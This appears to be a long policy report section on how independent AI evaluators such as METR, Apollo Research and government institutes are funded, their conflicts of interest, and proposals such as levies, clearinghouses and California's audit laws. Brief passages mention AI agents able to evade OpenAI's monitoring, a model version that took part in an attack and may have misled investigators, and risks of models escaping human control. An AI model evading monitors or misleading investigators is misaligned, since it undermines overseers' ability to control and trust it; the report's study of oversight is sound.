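Apollo Research used to be a nonprofit project. In January, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because it expected demand to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors are paying for a product team, which is starting with software to monitor AI coding agents. Irregular, another commercial evaluator, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors including Sequoia Capital, which had also invested in OpenAI.

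Accenture is far larger than any of these. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion revenue, so Accenture would easily survive without the work. But it has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

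Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have given some money to outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund, which they launched in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Together with several philanthropists, they committed more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the grants until the Forum took over in 2025. Spread over three years, $10 million comes to $3.3 million a year, about two-fifths of what METR spent in 2024. Anthropic also has its own $5 million programme for research on a subject it chose, how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees work independently and publish their tests.

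### A fair comparison with AI companies' spending

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5, about 600 times what METR spent in all of 2024. Most of that money went into building products, so the ratio is a poor measure of the balance between companies and their evaluators.

It is fairer to compare money meant for evaluation. METR's 2024 spending, Transluce's annual target and half of AVERI's two-year budget add up to about $26 million. If Epoch AI and FAR.AI also spent all their large grants within a year, which is unlikely, the total would be about $78 million. Anthropic expects to invest about $200 million a year alongside Accenture. The nonprofit total mixes different years and includes research and advocacy, so these five organisations probably spend less than that on testing. However, it leaves out commercial evaluators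 and any growth at METR since 2024. The best comparison would be with what AI companies spend on testing their own models, but they rarely publish that figure.

The market for ordinary assurance is much bigger. The British government study that counted 524 assurance firms in 2024 estimated that they employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 specialised in AI assurance, and many of the others offered it alongside consulting or software. The study suggested the market could grow to more than £6.5 billion by 2035. Most of this money isn't available to people who want to contest an AI system, because clients generally pay to check systems they sell or use themselves.

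A shortage of staff may limit evaluators more than a shortage of money. The six METR employees working inside Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's workforce. If Google, Meta and OpenAI each wanted six as well, METR would have 11 people left to run the organisation, raise money and do its other research. Demand is likely to grow because, according to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

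### How the money can affect an evaluation

A company that pays for an evaluation can insist on secrecy or hire someone else next time. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open. Even if the scores were accurate, readers lacked information they needed to judge the scores.

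Some evaluators have adopted rules to limit clients' influence. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and bars staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest. FAR.AI limits income from AI developers to 10% of its revenue, according to its statement *We are committed to transparency*. This reduces its financial dependence on developers, but it also signs confidentiality agreements that often stop it from commenting on tests of unreleased models.

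Apollo's monitoring software creates another possible conflict. Apollo wants to sell it first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, some of which it may also evaluate. Apollo could lose a sale by giving a harsh evaluation, even if its evaluation fee didn't depend on the result. It has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. Whether they can prevent this pressure will depend on how much they learn about individual evaluations and sales.

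Donated credits can be worth as much as a large grant. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of them in six days at OpenAI, which is as much as METR spent in total over about 18 days of 2024. Barnes wrote that several AI companies also gave METR free access for research unconnected with any evaluation. If a company withdrew its credits after a critical report, METR would have to pay for them, do less research or use another company's models. The company could also let the arrangement lapse, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was retaliating. METR's funding page doesn't put a value on its free tokens, but MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, estimates in *Financial Transparency* that the access it received from OpenAI in 2026 was worth $120,000.

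Philanthropic donors don't usually have a product under test, but they influence which risks evaluators study. Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. It has also funded AVERI and SecureBio. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it helped start Apollo through a programme on "potential risks from advanced AI" (Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research*). A project to check a recruitment tool for discrimination doesn't fit easily into such a programme. This may help explain why several organisations study whether AI agents could escape human control while hardly anyone audits welfare systems in Latin America.

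Some donors have also invested in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient's main funders, invested in Anthropic. So did Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported METR and Epoch AI. An investor might prefer mild findings about Anthropic, but all three funded AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so these investments can't have been their original reason for supporting it. Epoch AI itself holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

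Evaluators and AI companies also hire from the same small group of people. Barnes argued that METR needs staff who might otherwise work at AI companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. The best-paid person in METR's 2024 tax return received about $274,000, including pay from a related organisation. Suppose an AI company would pay that person $800,000 a year, and writing a harsh report would lower their chance of an offer from 50% to 40%. The report would cost them an expected $53,000 a year, even if nobody at the company threatened them. However, the company might also find them more attractive because they are good at finding faults.

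### The 2026 dispute over independence

These ties became controversial in September, when Dario Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator. SE Gyges replied that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small to be a meaningful check on it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that accountants with similar personal ties to a client would have to step aside, and that taking tokens worth millions of dollars was incompatible with financial independence.

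Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's funding to a programme that Coefficient had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had always expected the money to reach METR, but admitted having no proof. Even if the suspicion is correct, it would show that Coefficient wanted to support METR, not that Anthropic had any say in METR's work.

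Gyges's objection about METR's size is harder to answer, because about 35 people can't watch a company that employs thousands. METR once took a similar view of its role, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits and that it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight". METR has gained far more access since then.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think evaluators are too closely tied to the leading AI companies. Critics have pointed to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI safety. They have also pointed out that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board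 of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended.

The White House favours letting the industry police itself, and one official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise. But if evaluators are too close to the companies, letting the companies evaluate themselves would make the problem worse. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models. They would have plenty of expertise and no reason to be lenient, but each would gain from making its competitors look bad.

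*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, objects to METR for political reasons. It criticises the METR chief executive's views on immigration and METR's work with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government. It also warns that AI safety experts are using government connections to gain power over technology companies. Gyges had almost the opposite worry, that METR had none of the power of a government regulator. The group's complaints about politics and RAND don't show that METR got anything wrong.

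In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) looked beyond METR and mapped the links between the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism and the billionaires who fund them. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, had worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that has also directed money to METR. Bak-Coleman repeatedly found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

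The map shows who has worked for or paid whom, but not whether these ties have changed any finding. Bak-Coleman argues that the ties matter anyway, because evaluators can't provide oversight if the public doesn't trust them to be independent. METR's own conflict policy uses a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew everything about a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

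In December, Bak-Coleman examined AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He points out that the standard's checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company under test or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently did or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

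Bak-Coleman gives examples of what the checklist misses. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in the assessment, but could still answer "No" to the standard's question about simultaneous employment. A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention it. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI. None of these ties shows that the evaluators were lenient, and former employees may know best where to look for faults.

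The standard is also lenient about competitors owning stakes in evaluators. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November, took investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still owned a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. It's unclear from the companies' announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. By contrast, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let members of their medical guideline panels who have ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations affected.

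METR's main defence is that it takes no funding from the companies it assesses. It also tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any remaining ones in its reports. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good explanation for the ties, but it doesn't make them harmless. METR's refusal of cash is a stronger defence, although it doesn't cover free tokens or the prospect of a job.

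### What METR's criticism of companies can show

In October METR published two sets of findings that embarrassed companies that supply its tokens, which it probably would have avoided if it were protecting them. On the 20th, five days after Anthropic announced that METR's staff had started work inside the company, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Two days later METR reported several ways in which OpenAI's agents could avoid the company's monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI also wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards.

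These reports make it unlikely that METR simply suppresses bad news. We can't tell from them which questions METR chose not to ask, or whether it would have been harsher without its ties. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in its reviews in May, October and November. It may have agreed because Anthropic was right. But a company might also tolerate a lot of criticism from an evaluator that supports its main conclusion, because the criticism makes the support more convincing.

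Medical researchers can measure the influence of funding because they have thousands of studies to compare. In 2017 a review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers were 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. A similar comparison for AI would need evaluators with and without ties to a company to examine the same evidence, but so far METR has often been the only outsider to see it.

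## Ways to pay evaluators without making them dependent

Nobody has yet measured whether AI evaluators report differently when the company under test pays them, but economists have measured this for pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the auditors for about half of 473 factories. They had other experts repeat some of the measurements to check whether the auditors had told the truth.

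### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factories in the study chose and paid private firms to do it. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while three visits to a typical textile plant and the laboratory work cost about 40,000. At the prices factories paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

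The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the chosen factories and paid them from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor had been. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

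Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at factories still under the old system. For particulates (soot and dust from boilers), auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

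Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution when the pool paid them, so better firms joining the experiment can't explain the improvement. But some false reporting continued. Auditors paid by the pool still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where only 14% of the repeat readings fell.

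The factories with independently paid auditors also polluted less. Their emissions fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories improved. Those factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

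Both results may be harder to achieve with AI. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading using a standard method, but two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model is likely to escape human control. An honest report also gives a developer little reason to change anything unless a regulator, customer or court is likely to act on it.

### Why choice and checking have to change together

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped, and they argue that each change would have done less without the others.

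Suppose an AI auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and expects five more years of work, worth $1 million in total. If an honest but harsh report would raise its chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, honesty would cost it an expected $400,000. If someone repeats one audit in five, always detects a false report when repeating an audit, and bars the auditor responsible, lying would cost it an expected $200,000. The table compares these costs with those of an auditor who expects the same amount of work from a pool that ignores the auditor's past findings when assigning audits.

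| Who chooses the auditor | Nobody repeats audits | Someone repeats one audit in five |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Honesty costs $400,000; lying costs nothing | Honesty costs $400,000; lying costs $200,000 |
| A pool, at random | Neither costs anything | Honesty costs nothing; lying costs $200,000 |

If the developer chooses the auditor, lying remains cheaper for the auditor than reporting honestly, even with repeat audits. Random assignment removes the reward for pleasing the developer, but without repeat audits the auditor has no financial reason to do the work properly or refuse a bribe.

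Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron, which could dismiss it. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001 and Andersen in 2002. Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did. The Accenture staff who evaluate Anthropic could also depend on their client far more than Accenture does.

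Enron is only one case, and most companies that pay their own auditors don't collapse. Credit ratings allow a better comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

After Enron, Congress left companies to pay their own auditors but limited the other services those auditors could sell them. It also created a board that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Gujarat's experience suggests this would not have been enough, because auditors there reported falsely despite a three-year limit.

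### A levy on AI companies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending (money for lasting assets such as data centres and chips) on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could also contribute. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators assigned to a single company would have to leave that assignment after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference. They leave the rules on publishing results to future standards.

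In July 2025 they expected the levy to raise $10 million to $50 million from each company, which they compared to the average audit bill of a large American company. Spending has grown a great deal since then. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) put planned 2026 spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, and 0.05% of that is $370 million, 45 times what METR spent in 2024. That sum would pay for at most 37 investigations like the two-month one that METR estimated would cost more than $10 million.

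The fund would receive less than $370 million, because these companies also build warehouses and run data centres for ordinary cloud customers. If half of their spending counted as general-purpose AI, the levy would raise $185 million, enough for 18 investigations. If a tenth counted, it would raise $37 million, enough for three. The companies would want to count as little as possible, so the fund would need the power to check their figures.

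A levy on capital spending would also miss some of the most important developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would pay the levy on those data centres. Charging companies for the computing power they use to develop AI, whether they own or rent it, would tie each company's payment more closely to the models that need testing.

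It's also unclear how independent the fund would be. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, could start it by expanding its AI Safety Fund. But a nonprofit first managed that fund's grants and the Forum later took over, so a new fund that starts with an independent manager may not keep one. A large contributor could also threaten to leave a voluntary fund. On the figures above, Amazon would supply 30% of the money. If Amazon left, the fund would have less money but could still pay someone to evaluate Amazon's models, whereas an evaluator hired by Amazon might lose its funding for that work.

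A pooled fund would also give investigators more choice of tools. OpenAI supplied the credits for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigators used one of OpenAI's models to read the agents' records, and that a version of that model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The fund could buy access to another company's model, but OpenAI might refuse to let a competitor's model read its internal records. Investigators could avoid that problem by running a model with public weights on computers the fund controlled, if the model was good enough.

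Even $370 million would not quickly produce more qualified evaluators. If a fund tried to create 45 organisations like METR, they would soon be competing for the same few people. In its first years, the fund might do more good by training new evaluators than by commissioning as many audits as it could afford.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, 2026) comes closer to the Gujarat experiment. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would pay for the system but could no longer choose a lenient auditor.

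Random assignment would be difficult with so few AI evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, the clearinghouse can't choose at random. It could instead match auditors to audits by expertise, but its officials would then need to explain their choices, because favouritism would be harder to detect than in a lottery.

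Opt-in fees are a more serious weakness. Although Gujarat required audits, about 30% of the factories in the study failed to submit one each year. An AI company that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse, leaving the others to cover the clearinghouse's fixed costs. If those costs were $50 million a year and five companies split them equally, each would pay $10 million. If two left, the remaining three would each pay almost $17 million and have more reason to leave too. Companies would be more likely to stay if governments or large customers refused to buy from those that left.

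Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral, expert oversight. They therefore want Congress to have agencies oversee private auditors. This would bring in outside expertise, but a president who can pressure an agency could also pressure the officials who assign the auditors. Assigning auditors by published criteria, with a lottery among equally qualified firms, would make such pressure harder to hide.

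Other proposals change who pays evaluators but still let developers choose them. In June 2026 Anthropic called for government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would publish their reviews and say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. But because each developer would still engage its own evaluator, it could replace a strict one with a lenient one even if a public fund paid both.

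The committee also describes two schemes in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois will give its attorney general and emergency management agency access to audit reports, while the public will see high-level summaries. A draft federal bill would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the US attorney general. These rules make it harder to hide a bad report, but a developer can still look for an auditor who is unlikely to write one.

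### California's voluntary scheme

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors whom the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one, but a company that does may pay "reasonable market rates" as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The verification organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but don't have to report what they found.

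AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who checks an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law on behalf of someone else must join a public register. Auditors pay fees to fund the register, and the public can report misconduct. An auditor can't assign anyone to an audit who worked on the system for the company in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

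Auditors must give their reports to the company and disclose in them any gaps in the evidence or access they had. Neither law requires the company to publish these reports, so it could hire several auditors and show customers only the best result. If a system had a serious fault and each of three auditors had an independent 60% chance of finding it, the company would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting at least one clean report. SB 813 makes some audits relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm, so a clean report could also help the company in court. The other side could request the unpublished reports, but only after suing.

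Gujarat's old system had similar protections, including certified auditors, penalties for false reports and limits on repeat work. California's auditors may still behave better, because they must keep their evidence for at least ten years and will probably earn enough to do the work properly. But neither California law sets up routine re-audits, and both let the company choose its auditor. The agency could learn more about audit quality by repeating a random sample of audits than by waiting for complaints.

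Fathom, the philanthropically funded nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, expects companies to volunteer anyway. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification would give them more legal certainty and a signal that customers trust. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because it feared California would create its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

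A voluntary scheme could prepare the way for a compulsory one. Two California laws passed in 2025 lost their audit requirements in the legislature, according to the committee's analysis. An early version of one of them, on advanced models, would have required yearly audits and sent the results to the state attorney general. Business groups objected to another bill partly because they considered the supply of AI auditors and standards "virtually non-existent". SB 813 and AB 1405 weaken that objection by creating recognised auditors first. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

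California is considering compulsory testing. In November it published recommendations from a state agency advised by four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The agency recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue legislation quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

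None of the main proposals in the governor's announcement covers who would choose or pay the testers. If lawmakers make testing compulsory but keep SB 813's payment rules, there will be more audits, but developers will still hire their own auditors. Changing the rules later would be harder, because the auditing firms would by then have clients they would not want to lose.

### Insurers and compulsory fees

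Insurers have a reason to want strict audits, since they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie trace the idea to an 1865 steam boiler explosion at a German brewery. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection bodies. AI insurers could charge less to companies that pass a credible audit, or choose and pay the auditor themselves.

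Suppose an insurer covers a $100 million loss that has a 2% chance of happening each year. If an audit led to repairs that halved the chance, it would save the insurer an expected $1 million a year. The insurer would gain even if it paid $600,000 for the audit, the upper estimate for a basic audit of an AI developer. But the insurer would have little reason to look for harm that its policy doesn't cover or that rarely leads to a claim. A recruitment tool could reject thousands of people unfairly and cost the insurer almost nothing if none of them sued.

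A fault in a popular model could also cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, and the total might be more than an insurer could pay. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that such risks are harder to insure than car accidents, and argue that insurance will need clear liability laws to work. Without those laws, developers could leave others to bear the losses and would have less reason to buy insurance or pay for audits.

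Governments could instead require developers to pay a fee, so that none could avoid the cost by opting out. The companies that pay might still gain influence over how the money is spent. American drug companies pay fees that fund much of the government's review of new drugs, and every five years they negotiate with the regulator over its goals, including how fast it works. AI developers would have a strong interest in similar deadlines, because a week's delay to a new model can cost them more than an audit. They would have less to bargain with if the law set the fee by a formula and the testing schedule were decided separately.

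### Money for challengers companies would not choose

A union that suspects a recruitment tool of discrimination would struggle to get money from any of these schemes. Koivula and Tlaie would require evaluators to have a record of red-teaming and strong internal security, and the clearinghouse would accept only accredited firms. These conditions are sensible for handling an unreleased model, but they are unnecessary for testing a product that anyone can use and would exclude many of the people most likely to notice a problem.

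The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change how employers behave. More money for the audits required by that law would not help applicants whose complaints the law doesn't cover.

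California's register could be another obstacle. A group that tests a public chatbot through ordinary accounts probably wouldn't need to join, because it isn't examining internal controls. But a community group that checked an employer's safeguards on behalf of job applicants might have to register, pay a yearly fee and submit written procedures. The state could reduce the risk by publishing clear exemptions and charging small nonprofits little or nothing.

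A levy fund could reserve part of its money to support these groups directly. Five per cent of $370 million is $18.5 million, enough for 370 tests at $50,000 each, the price of the hypothetical recruitment test discussed earlier. Even if the levy raised only a tenth as much, the same share would pay for 37 tests. A panel with no members from AI companies could choose the projects and pay for translators, local experts and volunteers' time as well as computing power. It would also need to accept proposals about ordinary products, since a fund designed for the most advanced models might otherwise exclude a cheap recruitment tool.

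California's utilities regulator can order an electricity, gas, water or telephone company to pay the reasonable costs, including lawyers and experts, of a consumer group that makes a substantial contribution to a decision involving that company. The group doesn't need the company's approval, but it must show financial hardship and cover its own costs until the regulator makes an award. The company can usually recover the money through its customers' bills.

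The same rule could help a union contest an AI system, and groups that can't afford to wait for payment could get an advance. But a utilities regulator holds formal proceedings in which it can demand records and must consider the evidence, and most AI systems never go through such a proceeding. Lawmakers would have to create one before they could pay anyone to take part.

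## Public evaluation infrastructure

Grants and court awards usually pay for one challenge at a time, so the next challenger has to recruit experts, write test questions and negotiate access again. A public body can keep its experts, questions and access agreements in place between tests and spread their cost over many systems. It can also work with classified material and, if lawmakers allow it, force a company to hand over records, which a private challenger can do only through a lawsuit.

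Governments have funded institutes that test AI systems for the public and decide for themselves what to test. They have also funded computers, test sets and secure access that outsiders can use to run their own tests. They designed most of these shared facilities for scientific research and hardly any for people who want to contest an AI system.

### Three government testers

The US government has renamed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which implies about $80 million a year for AISI. The think tank IFP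 puts CAISSI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because IFP's figure includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the British technology department. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). By contrast, NIST (2026) said at the end of September that CAISI's Frontier Assessment team was not hiring.

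| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, with £120 million more promised | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with no permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and access to models, and fine companies |
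| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with the main developers | Voluntary agreements, often covering versions with weaker safeguards | OpenAI has granted access to one model; power to compel access since August 2026 |
| Published results | Research, a report on trends, joint tests | Stopped publishing reports on models in 2026 | Joint tests |

CAISI has had much better access to models than one would expect from its budget. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Few private evaluators, even better-funded ones, get this much access.

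The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the company is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or ask for source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, about a thousand times the price of a basic audit. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so the Office may be unable to evaluate a model that a company uses only internally or releases only to American partners.

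### What a well-equipped institute would cost

IFP estimated how much funding CAISI would need to do all the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A limited version of the center, able to run basic evaluations and write basic standards, would cost $26 million a year. A fully equipped one would cost $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, about the cost of the limited version, but it prepared that request before models such as Anthropic's Mythos showed how well AI could carry out cyberattacks.

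Most of the $84 million would pay for people. IFP set computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million, and outside contracts at 10%, or about $7.1 million. The computing budget would cover about 14 investigations like METR's six days at OpenAI. It would be too small for many of the long agent runs AISI uses to find what new models can do, unless developers supplied free credits.

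IFP also calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as the UK does. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, since testing a model costs about the same regardless of the size of the government paying for it. The $84 million estimate is a better target because it is based on the work to be done.

A common objection to relying on government testers is that the government pays too little. IFP assumed a typical salary of $195,200, which is near the top of the ordinary federal scale. That is about 70% of what METR's best-paid employee received in 2024, and AI companies can pay several times as much. IFP wants NIST to use special authorities to pay senior researchers more. With overheads, IFP's assumed cost is about $350,000 per person, so CAISI's $10 million would employ 28 technical staff if it spent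 nothing on computing.

AISI's experience suggests that low pay makes hiring harder but not impossible. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, roughly IFP's figure, and still recruited over 100 technical staff. But it could also offer them a growing budget and early access to models. An institute that loses either may struggle to recruit at the same salaries.

### Political control and borrowed access

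CAISI, the US AI testing centre, shows how quickly a government can weaken its own tester. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By June the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In October officials planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

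Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. No one has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders can't check unpublished findings, use them in a lawsuit or rely on them when choosing a product.

The centre's aims create another conflict. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed among its focus areas supporting AI adoption throughout the US economy and shaping the international environment to favour American AI. A report that an American model is dangerous would serve the public but make that work harder. The EU's AI Office has a similar conflict because it enforces the AI Act and also promotes European AI.

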